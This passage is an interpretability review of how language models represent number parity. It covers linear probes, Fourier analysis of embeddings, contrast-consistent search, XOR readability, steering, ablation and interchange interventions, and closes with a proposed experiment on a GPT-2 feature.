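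The sweep also needs several wordings for each type of prompt, since a result from one wording may not hold for others. Each wording should use every two-digit ending equally often, except for single-token years such as 1700. Repeating the prompts with 1611 and 1811 would test whether the century matters. Testing matched random features would show how large the two differences can be by chance.

A CLT feature's decoder vectors are fixed, so only its activation needs sweeping. One calculation shows which tokens the feature promotes, and it can include words such as "twelve" and "thirteen" as well as numerals. In models that write numbers one digit at a time, the position also matters. When Gemma 2 9B was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons that reliably distinguished between units-digit problems. A sweep at that position alone could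 miss a parity feature that becomes active one or two digits later.

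## Reading parity from a model's activations

Probing starts from a property, such as "this number is odd", and looks for it anywhere in the model's activations, whereas an input sweep starts from one feature and records what activates it. A linear probe for parity calculates a score w · h + c from an activation vector h, and a positive score means odd. Training sets w and c using examples labelled odd or even. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general form, with a separate score for each possible class.

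If the probe succeeds, odd and even inputs lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. But it has to succeed on numbers it wasn't trained on. Otherwise it may only have memorised a list, as a single unit can with GPT-2's 100 two-digit tokens.

### What a spike at period 2 means

Before researchers trained probes on number embeddings, many of them looked for repeating patterns with Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence down into waves. Here the sequence is the embeddings e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on, up to N numbers. For a wave that repeats every two numbers, the calculation is simply alternate addition and subtraction:

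F = (e(0) − e(1) + e(2) − e(3) + …) / √N = (√N / 2) × (average even embedding − average odd embedding).

The squared length of F is the power at period 2. A spike is a power well above that of neighbouring frequencies, so a spike at period 2 means the average even embedding differs noticeably from the average odd one.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. Even a list of how often each number appears in web text had the same spikes.

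They then trained three models with different architectures, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens, and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its embedding. They report κ (Cohen's kappa), which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. For parity, a κ of 96 corresponds to 98% accuracy.

| Source of the number representation | κ for parity | κ for the last digit |
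| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network from 1997) | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Chance | Chance |

All four have spikes at period 2, but only the transformer and Gated DeltaNet have embeddings from which a linear probe can recover parity.

### Why the averages can differ when the classes overlap

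Fu and colleagues proved that a spike of any size is compatible with a linear probe that barely beats guessing. Their proof constructs an embedding with a single coordinate. For parity it is

e(n) = A × (0 if n is even, 1 if n is odd) + B × (n divided by 2, rounded down).

A separates even from odd, and B spreads the numbers out by size. With A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 9, the results are as follows:

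| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Difference between averages | Best accuracy with one threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | 1 | 60% |

The power at period 2 is 2.5 in both rows, but in the second row even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so any threshold misclassifies about half of them. With N numbers, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + 1/N, or 50.1% for a thousand numbers.

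The theorem also covers the reverse case, where there is no power at period 2 and the two averages coincide. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can then beat chance. This is slightly too strong, because a threshold can classify more than half the examples correctly if the classes are skewed in opposite directions. But a perfect linear probe is still impossible, and logistic regression, the usual way to train one, would learn nothing.

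Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so separating the classes depends on how much the numbers within each class vary along the direction that separates the averages. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variation was about a hundred times smaller. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, the LSTM's κ rose from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit.

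### Where readable parity comes from

To find out what in the training text makes parity readable, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered data, or with limits on which tokens could interact. Spikes appeared every time. The probes' success varied a great deal, as their scores for the last digit show:

| Training condition | What the model could no longer learn from | κ for the last digit |
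| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | Nothing removed | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | Some of the relations between numbers | 77.2 |
| One number per segment | All relations between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | Everything except one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | The link between a number and the words around it | 28.8 |
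| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | Everything except frequency | Chance |

With one number per segment, κ for parity was still 85.9, or about 93% accuracy. That model never processed two numbers together, so it must have learned parity from the words that accompany odd and even numbers, not from counting, sums or pairs such as "1 and 2". An embedding can therefore separate odd from even numbers without the model having applied a parity rule.

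In the last row, frequency produced the spikes but did not make parity readable. This is further evidence that frequency alone can't explain which start years activate Goodfire's Feature 399423.

Word statistics can produce a good deal of structure in embeddings. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) showed that months form a circle and years a smooth curve even in simple word embeddings, which are learned only from how often words appear near each other. A linear probe could recover the year from these embeddings. The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because other words also vary with the season.

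This theory probably doesn't explain the spikes at period 2. If the association between years fades exponentially with the distance between them, as Karkada and colleagues found, faster waves are weaker, and a period of 2 is the fastest possible for whole numbers. Nearness in time would also make 1711 and 1712 similar, whereas a parity probe relies on a difference between them.

Training on arithmetic can also make parity readable, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, probes recovered parity and the last digit almost perfectly. With three-digit sums, where every number was one token, probes on the embeddings stayed near chance. But one of those models still learned to add pairs that were not in its training data, so a failed probe on the embeddings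 is weak evidence that a model cannot produce answers of the right parity.

The number base mattered too. Training on base-15 addition made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable. With base 16, probes stayed at chance, even though a number's last digit still determines whether it is even. According to Fu and colleagues, this is because 10 and 15 are products of different primes, so adding last digits in those bases splits into smaller independent problems, whereas 16 is a power of 2, so it doesn't split this way.

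Readable structure may help a model learn arithmetic. Of two language models fine-tuned on addition, the one first trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one first trained with random numbers. But the random numbers also kept the second model from learning anything else about numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parity.

### Parity in GPT-2's embeddings

Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small, using the 819 numbers below 1,000 that it represents as single tokens. The κ for parity was 99.4, so the probe classified about 99.7% of the numbers correctly. κ was 99.9 for the last digit and −3.5, slightly worse than guessing, for the remainder after division by 3.

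The failure at 3 makes the success at 2 more convincing. Both tests used the same probe, embeddings and numbers, so a method that could find any regular pattern, even one the embeddings didn't contain, should have succeeded at 3 too.

This removes one obstacle to the parity explanation of Feature 399423. The model doesn't need to compute that 11 and 37 are both odd, because their embeddings already encode it. But the same signal is also compatible with the rival explanations. For example, a feature that had learned that pairs of numbers often start with an odd one would also need its input to distinguish odd from even.

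If feature 399423 depends on the start year's parity, that information must also reach later tokens, because the feature is active at the end of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", several tokens after "11". Attention heads copy information through a linear map, so they could carry parity forward, but they might also discard it. Fu and colleagues also probed GPT-2's middle layers on numbers of up to six digits, which take two or three tokens, and the κ for parity was 100. But they probed each number's last token, which already contains the last digit, so the result doesn't show whether parity reaches later tokens. A useful experiment for Goodfire's feature would be to train a probe for the start year's parity at the end of the sentence and check whether the probe's direction overlaps with the feature's encoder vector.

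### Searching for truth without labels

The probes described so far learned from correct labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is meant to find out without labels whether a model represents a statement as true. The way CCS fails led researchers to a surprising claim about XOR.

CCS starts by turning each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". (The name is unrelated to contrast features: the model processes the two texts separately, and neither needs to contain an opposite.) The method then works as follows:

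1. Run the model on both texts and record an activation vector for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". This removes the obvious difference between the two endings.
3. Train a linear probe whose outputs, p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text, lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from making the first term zero by outputting 0.5 every time.

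Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy both terms of the loss perfectly. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an odd number of words and 0 otherwise, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so a probe that detects only the parity of the word count, and nothing about truth, has zero loss.

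The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

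A more natural distraction had a similar effect. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Simpler methods that look for the largest variation in the activations behaved much the same, and Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that one of them is 97–98% as effective as CCS on the original tests. The logical consistency that inspired CCS therefore seems to contribute little to its performance.

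*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction in step 2. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent may not be truth. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found a version of CCS that has an exact solution, performs about as well, and doesn't depend on a random start. Its results are repeatable, but the most prominent remaining difference still may not be truth.

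*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a wider test on Llama 3.1 8B. The test used political statements that a method could sort by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when prompted for accuracy. A search for parity using pairs such as "11 is odd" and "11 is even" might likewise find a feature for the number's size instead.

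### The claim that models represent arbitrary XORs

The probes' success in the "Banana" experiment implies, oddly, that Chinchilla's activations contained the XOR of a random word and a label. To get a low loss, the probe's output has to be high for "Shed" in the "positive" text and low for "Shed" in the "negative" text, and the reverse for "Banana". This is the XOR of the word and the label. If the activations were just the sum of a contribution from the word and one from the label, subtracting the averages would remove the label's contribution and leave the word's, which is the same in both texts. A linear probe's outputs for the two texts would then rise and fall together, but a low loss requires them to move in opposite directions.

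In the discussion that followed the paper, one of its authors suggested that when a model linearly represents two features, it may often represent their XOR too, even if the XOR has no obvious use. Another interpretability researcher found this general claim hard to believe, partly because there are so many possible combinations. Ten features, for example, have 1,013 XORs of two or more.

Probes also often work on new kinds of data. Suppose we train a probe to detect whether the first number is odd, using only sums whose second number is even. In these sums, "the first number is odd" and "the sum is odd" always agree, so if the model represents both equally strongly, the probe will give them equal weight. When the second number is odd, the two always disagree and cancel out, so the probe does no better than chance. Real probes sometimes fail on new data, but rarely this badly.

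The sceptic tested the claim in January 2024 on Llama 2 13B, using true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes at the final full stop, in layer 14, recovered the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although this combination has no obvious use for a model. Subtracting the averages of the negated and unnegated statements made "contains not" unreadable, but the XOR remained readable. Random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" gave similar results.

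The researcher then shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the weights' overall distribution. Probes could still recover the name and the "not", but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR in the activations, because the OR of the two features matches their XOR in three of the four cases. So the XOR in the trained model wasn't merely a result of the probe having thousands of dimensions to search.

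Attempts to repeat this gave less clear results. On product reviews in another model, probes recovered the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%. In Pythia 70M, a much smaller model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. These checks were quick and informal, but they count against the strongest form of the claim, that every pair of features has a readable XOR.

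### Why an unused XOR might be readable

If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab,

where ab is 1 only when both are 1. A probe that can already read a and b needs only some trace of ab to read their XOR. The proposed explanations differ in where this trace comes from.

One possibility is that the model computes XORs because they are useful. Negation reverses the truth of a statement, so the XOR of "contains not" and the truth of the unnegated statement gives the truth of the statement as written. A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers, before it has identified which ones the text requires. With a, b and their XOR available, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b by simple addition. Usefulness is a less convincing explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana", unless the model computes combinations indiscriminately.

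Alternatively, the trace could come from mixed features. A model that has learned about the basketball player Michael Jordan probably has a feature for "first name Michael and second name Jordan", which is an ab term. It probably has no such feature for "Alice" and "not", but many features might each correlate slightly with that combination, and a probe could add them up. The sceptic thought this was the most likely explanation, but was surprised that adding up such weak correlations would give nearly perfect accuracy.

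Interference between features could have the same effect. An attention head has a fixed total of attention, so attending to one word may leave less for another. Suppose one part of the activations contains a exactly, and another contains a copy of a, called r, that is 10% weaker whenever b is present. Then r = a − 0.1ab, and a probe can calculate the XOR as 20r − 19a + b. The model doesn't use this difference, but the probe can amplify it. The large weights also amplify any noise, so this kind of XOR should be harder to read than a or b.

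Random networks can also produce traces of parity in their activations. In one informal experiment with untrained MLPs, XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Language models do often represent the same information in several ways.

The clearest later evidence comes from a trained toy model. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one layer of neurons to output the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only a few of which were active at once. For any two inputs, its neurons fell into four groups, according to whether each input had a positive or a negative weight. These are representative activations, leaving out noise from the other inputs:

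| Inputs | Group A (both weights positive) | Group B1 (only the first positive) | Group B2 (only the second positive) | Group C (both negative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes AND from its activations as 4(A + C − B1 − B2). The same activations also give XOR as 6.67(B1 + B2 − 2C), although the network was not trained to compute it. Newgas points out that changing the output weights can produce any other function of the two inputs.

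These numbers also help explain why probes carry over to new data. The first input alone is 4A + 2.67B1 − 4B2 − 2.67C. Taken together, the weights for XOR are more than twice as large as these. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so when a plain feature and an XOR fit the training examples equally well, the probe relies more on the plain feature. If the XOR varies half as much as the plain feature, a simple probe gives it half the weight. On the new data, the XOR then cancels only a quarter of the plain feature's signal, so the probe still gets the right answer.

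Llama 2 fits this pattern. When the sceptic ranked directions by how much the model's activations varied along them, "contains not" appeared in the first direction and "begins with Alice" in the third. Their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

These results don't establish why Llama 2's XORs were so easy to read. The toy model makes it plausible that they were a by-product of training, since ordinary training for one function made another readable, but its inputs were far simpler than text. Whatever the cause, a linear probe may recover the parity of a sum from a model that represents the parities of the two addends, because the sum's parity is their XOR. This could happen even if no later part of the model depends on the sum's parity.

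If XORs of features arise by accident, they should become weaker with each feature added, as several participants in the discussion expected. A linear probe that recovered the parity of twenty random bits would therefore be much stronger evidence of a parity computation than one that recovered the parity of two numbers.

### Controls for a parity probe

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a standard safeguard called a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. For parity, they could randomly label fifty of the two-digit tokens "red" and fifty "blue", then test both probes on the same tokens in new sentences. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the colour probe is as accurate as the parity probe, the parity probe may have just memorised the label for each token.

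The same review describes a long-running debate over whether probes should be linear. One reason to prefer linear probes for the parity of a sum is that a probe with a hidden layer can read the parities of the two numbers from the activations and compute their XOR itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had combined them.

Random labels don't rule out accidental XORs, so a separate control is needed. Researchers could begin half the prompts with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", then train a second probe for the XOR of the name and the first number's parity, which the task doesn't require. If this probe is as accurate as the one for the parity of the sum, the first probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model computes the sum's parity.

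A parity probe must be tested on numbers held out of training. It is better to train on all four combinations of odd and even and hold out particular numbers, for example every sum that contains 36, 37, 58 or 59. Training on three combinations and testing on the fourth is too strict. If the training data leaves out sums of two odd numbers, the rule "at least one number is odd" fits all of it but gives the wrong answer on the test. A standard probe can fail in this way even if the model represents the parity of the sum as strongly as the parity of each number.

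The test should also include prompts on which shortcuts fail. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that classified requests to a language model in three ways at once. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right on 94.0% of ordinary requests, but on only 60.5% of 220 requests with misleading wording. A classifier that used only the words in the request fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probe had found more than individual words, but less than its score on ordinary requests suggested. For a parity probe in GPT-2, the sweep prompts that vary parity and contrast independently would serve the same purpose.

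The layer at which the probe succeeds also matters. Just before a model answers 36 + 59, its activations already favour "95", so a probe may recover that the sum is odd only because the answer is there. Parity that becomes readable only in the last layers could be a consequence of the answer and play no part in producing it. Parity that is readable earlier is more likely to help produce the answer, but it could still be an accidental XOR that the model never uses. Similarly, small transformers trained on brackets contained a readable nesting depth that they did not need.

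## Interventions that test what a feature does

Only interventions, not probes or input sweeps, can test what a feature causes. Researchers can remove the feature, add more of it, or replace its activation with its activation on another prompt.

### Removing, adding and swapping activations

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ablate (remove) a feature by setting its activation to zero on a prompt where it is normally active, without changing the rest of the model. This subtracts the feature's activation times its decoder vector from the residual stream. If the output changes, the feature was necessary for the original output on that prompt.

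Removing almost any active feature changes the output a little, so the effect of removing a feature needs to be compared with a control. Liu and Deng took features whose weights promote a coherent set of tokens, 100 per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how much removing each one changed the logit of its top token. As a control, they removed a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of tokens. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for coherent features and 0.02–0.13 for controls.

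Ablation confirms what the features add to the output, but Liu and Deng note that it is the wrong test for claims about a feature's encoder vector. Removing Feature 399423 after 1711 would test whether it makes GPT-2 favour even years, but not whether it is active because 11 is odd.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream, often on prompts where the feature is inactive. If the model then behaves differently, the added vector is sufficient to cause the change in that context and at that strength.

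An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a more specific claim, that the model follows a particular algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the model, and swap in that part's activation from a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues explain that researchers then make the same swap in the algorithm, and if the two outputs agree, that is evidence for the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory behind the method. The usual score is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the model agree, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls interchange intervention accuracy.

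Suppose the proposed algorithm finds the parity of each of two numbers and combines them with XOR. For 36 + 59, the first number is even, the second is odd and the sum is odd. A researcher copies one component's activation from a different sum into this one. The parity of the new answer depends on what the component represents:

| The component represents the parity of | Copied from 37 + 42 | Copied from 37 + 41 |
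| --- | --- | --- |
| The first number | Even | Even |
| The second number | Even | Odd, as before |
| The sum | Odd, as before | Even |

Two swaps are enough to tell these three roles apart. Ablation can't do this, because removing any of the three values could disrupt the answer.

Swaps can also distinguish a component that represents only parity from one that represents the last digit of the first number. The last-digit component would behave like the top row of the table. But copying its activation from 34 + 41 should change the answer from 95 to 93, whereas copying the parity component's activation would leave the answer at 95.

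The choice of the second prompt also matters when the numbers are years. In the greater-than experiments, Hanna and colleagues swapped in activations from a year ending in 01, which is a large change in the number's size. A test of parity needs a pair such as 1711 and 1712, which differ in parity but only slightly in size.

### Why steering towards even numbers proves little

It is possible to steer a model towards even numbers without finding any feature. Take the average unembedding vector of the even-number tokens, subtract the average for the odd-number tokens, and call the result w. Adding c × w to the residual stream just before the model computes its logits changes the average even logit minus the average odd logit by

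c × (w · w),

leaving aside the final normalisation. Since w · w is a squared length, the change is positive for any positive c. This would work in a model that made no use of parity, as long as the two averages differed.

Steering also bypasses the encoder. The experimenter decides when the feature is active, so the result doesn't show what normally activates it. This matters here because a parity rule has to respond correctly to its input.

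Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, make a similar point about reasoning. If steering a feature makes a model reconsider its answer, the feature may detect uncertainty, or it may only make the word "Wait" more likely. In one experiment, steering features that depend on a wide stretch of context raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on maths problems by 4.6 percentage points. Steering random features raised it by 3.6 points, so most of the benefit depended little on which features they steered.

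Features that steer well are often not the ones whose activations look most relevant. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores based on the 20 tokens its decoder vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely the 20 tokens become when the feature is steered after the neutral words "In my experience,". Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few scored highly on both. High input scores occurred mostly in early layers, and high output scores in late ones.

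One early feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with this feature made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

Arad and colleagues report that steering worked two to three times better once they filtered out features with low output scores. The filter accounts for only part of this improvement. On an existing benchmark, SAE steering had originally scored 0.19 and 0.14 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Their rerun without the filter scored 0.29 and 0.39, and the best filter raised these to 0.55 and 0.47.

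Later work supports the basic finding. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best way to steer, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple steering baselines. But a high output score for even numbers would fit every explanation of Feature 399423 in which GPT-2 responds to the feature. A low score wouldn't rule out a role in computing parity, because a feature can have a coherent effect without pushing the logits in one consistent direction, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

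### Reasoning features that respond to cue words

A common way to find features is to run a model on two kinds of text and keep the features that are much more active on one. Someone could use odd and even years to look for parity features this way. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the method finds features for reasoning or only for the words that often accompany it.

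The researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. For each combination, they selected the 100 SAE features that best separated written-out reasoning, such as worked solutions to maths problems, from general text. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into the general text. This made 45–90% of the features in each combination significantly more active, although a stray "wait" or "therefore" should not activate a feature for reasoning.

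That range includes small effects. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, 45 of the 100 features responded, 16 of them only weakly. The inserted words probably don't fully explain those 16.

In a second test of the remaining features, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum activation on reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced activation below 5% of that maximum. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many were active on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

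They suggest that sparsity itself may favour cue words. Suppose an activation has strength 1 in the direction of a cue and 0.1 in each of 100 other orthogonal directions, which together also have a norm of 1. If the sparsity penalty reduces each feature's activation by up to 0.25, the cue keeps 0.75 and the other directions drop to zero. The SAE then has a feature for the cue and none for the more varied pattern of reasoning.

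This argument doesn't count against a feature that represents whether a year is odd or even, because GPT-2's number embeddings already separate odd from even numbers along one direction. A sparse tool could therefore keep parity as easily as it keeps a cue.

The second test is also very demanding. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so features for much simpler concepts might fail it too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

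In a later study, Lin and colleagues measured how widely the input that influences a feature is spread across the preceding text. Features with a wider spread tended to respond less to inserted words (correlation −0.46), which supports the distinction between cue words and context.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the cue words, one of these SAEs detected 66% of the cases in which a model abandoned one line of reasoning for another, while SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. The model's activations therefore contain a sign of this behaviour, and at least part of the failure to detect it comes from the single-token SAEs. Because a contrast can span a whole phrase, while the parity of a year depends on a single token, these SAEs may be worse at finding contrast than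 parity.

The evidence from steering is mixed. Ma and colleagues steered three features in Gemma 3 12B and measured accuracy on two difficult tests. Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, in the worst case from 37.9% to 13.6%, and stayed the same in the sixth. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that steering a feature for expressions of surprise or realisation improved a DeepSeek model's reasoning, partly by making it verify its work more often. The two studies used different models and features, and the positive result is compatible with the cue-word explanation, because a feature that only makes the model write "wait" could still lead it to check its answer.

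### A label that fits only part of a feature's effect

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) question the usual practice of labelling a feature from its top-activating examples and confirming the label by steering at one strength. They steered features at a range of positive and negative strengths and compared them with groups of features and with random directions.

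The clearest example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B. In the texts that activate it most, the model mostly explains that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" contained such a disclaimer. If this label described what the feature causes, suppressing the feature should only have made disclaimers rarer. Moderate suppression did reduce them to 61.1% of answers, but the model also began writing as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%. The text was about as varied as normal, so the model's output had not broken down.

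A similar feature in Qwen3 1.7B gave a less clear result. When the researchers amplified it, disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4% and philosophical musing replaced them, but 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no additional clear case. The study therefore shows that a label can describe when a feature is active without describing what it causes, but not that this is common.

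Steering adds the same vector at every strength, so the change of voice must come from how later layers respond to different amounts of it. Later layers could also respond differently to Feature 399423 when it is strongly active after "pros and" than when it is less active after 1711. If so, "conceptual opposition" could describe the first case well but not the second.

### A quotient that probes can read but the output does not receive

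Interventions can also test the intermediate steps of a calculation. In Darade and Thorat (2026), *Represented Is Not Computed*, the task is to find one digit of a number N written in base B. A third number, D, gives the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 123, B = 10 and D = 1, the quotient is 12 and the answer is 2. With B = 2 and D = 0, the answer is the parity of N, so the task includes parity as a special case.

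Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch, which averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B not in the training data. At the token for D, a linear probe explained 96% of the variation in the quotient, compared with 50% for a linear formula applied directly to N, B and D. The probe result is consistent with the model calculating the quotient there and passing it on to the output, but doesn't establish that it does.

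Blocking the output positions from attending to the token for D reduced accuracy to 32%, so this attention route is necessary, but the result doesn't show what information the route carries. A second intervention therefore restored the route and replaced what the output positions read from it with activations from a different prompt.

Suppose the original prompt asks for the last digit of 123 in base 10, which is 3. If the route carries the quotient, activations from a prompt about 456 should change the answer to 6. If it carries only D, those activations should leave the answer at 3, but activations from a prompt with D = 1 should change it to 2.

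The results favoured the second account. When the two prompts differed only in D, the model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. When they differed only in N or only in B, it gave its original answer every time.

The quotient that probes can read may come more from the architecture than from the task. Probes could recover much of it from untrained networks, and training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that would preserve the models' performance. The routes they found carried N, B and D to the output mostly separately and kept accuracy at 93.4%.

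Their claim is narrow. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, where the model may calculate the quotient. Their results also pool all the bases, so they don't establish how the models handle parity in particular. But the experiment shows that a model can contain an accurate intermediate result in a plausible place without sending it from there to the output.

### A proposed test of Feature 399423

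No published study appears to have intervened on Feature 399423, so the experiment described here is a proposal and its results are predictions. Researchers would remove the feature by subtracting its contribution from GPT-2's MLP outputs at the feature's own layer and every later one. They would swap it by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on another.

| Intervention | Measurement | Parity rule | Contrast feature | Frequency bias |
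| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap between "from the year 1711 to 17" and "from the year 1712 to 17" | Preference for even years | Falls after 1711, rises after 1712 | Little change | Little change |
| Remove after "The pros and" | Probability of "cons" | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Remove where an even year is correct: "1737, 1752, 1711, 1786, 1793, 17" | Probability of a correct answer | Falls | Little change | Falls |
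| Remove where an odd year is correct: "1752, 1737, 1786, 1711, 1794, 17" | Probability of a correct answer | Little change | Little change | Rises |

The parity column assumes a rule that is active only after odd numbers.

The swap in the first row changes only the feature's activation. Suppose the activation is 4 after 1711 and 0 after 1712, and each unit adds 0.4 to the logit difference (the average even logit minus the average odd logit). Swapping should then lower the difference by 1.6 after 1711 and raise it by 1.6 after 1712. A contrast feature or a frequency bias would have similar activations on both prompts, so the swap would have little effect.

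Goodfire's heatmap already suggests that the activations differ. An intervention would also test whether GPT-2 responds as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts. If it doesn't, and no other component is compensating, the feature is probably an artefact of the CLT.

A successful swap would not establish a parity rule, because a feature that had learned pairs such as "1 and 2" would also be more active after 1711 than after 1712. Researchers should also swap activations between odd years, such as 1711 and 1787. This swap should change little if the feature follows a parity rule, but it should weaken the preference for even years after 1711 if the feature learned pairs.

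To test whether parity activates Feature 399423, researchers could train a parity probe on the start year's token at an earlier layer, then shift the activation along the probe's direction from odd to even. If the feature depends on parity, it should become inactive even though the rest of the information about the year is unchanged. That result would be better evidence for a parity rule than any row of the table.

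A test of what a feature does in "pros and cons" needs many word pairs, including some that are not opposites. If removing the feature makes "cons" and "wrong" less likely but not "pepper" after "salt and", the feature probably contributes to contrast. If all three words become less likely, it may simply help complete stock phrases.

The last two rows use lists that alternate between odd and even years but are otherwise random. Researchers would first have to check that GPT-2 Small continues these lists with the correct parity more often than chance. If it doesn't, the test is uninformative and they need another task. They should also check that the alternation doesn't activate a contrast feature. If it did, removing the feature would make even years less likely in both rows, as removing a frequency bias would, and only the "pros and cons" test would distinguish a contrast feature from a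 frequency bias.

Every removal needs a matched control like Liu and Deng's. The swaps should cover many pairs of neighbouring years, since any one pair may differ in other ways.

### How these tests can mislead

Interventions can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods. Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

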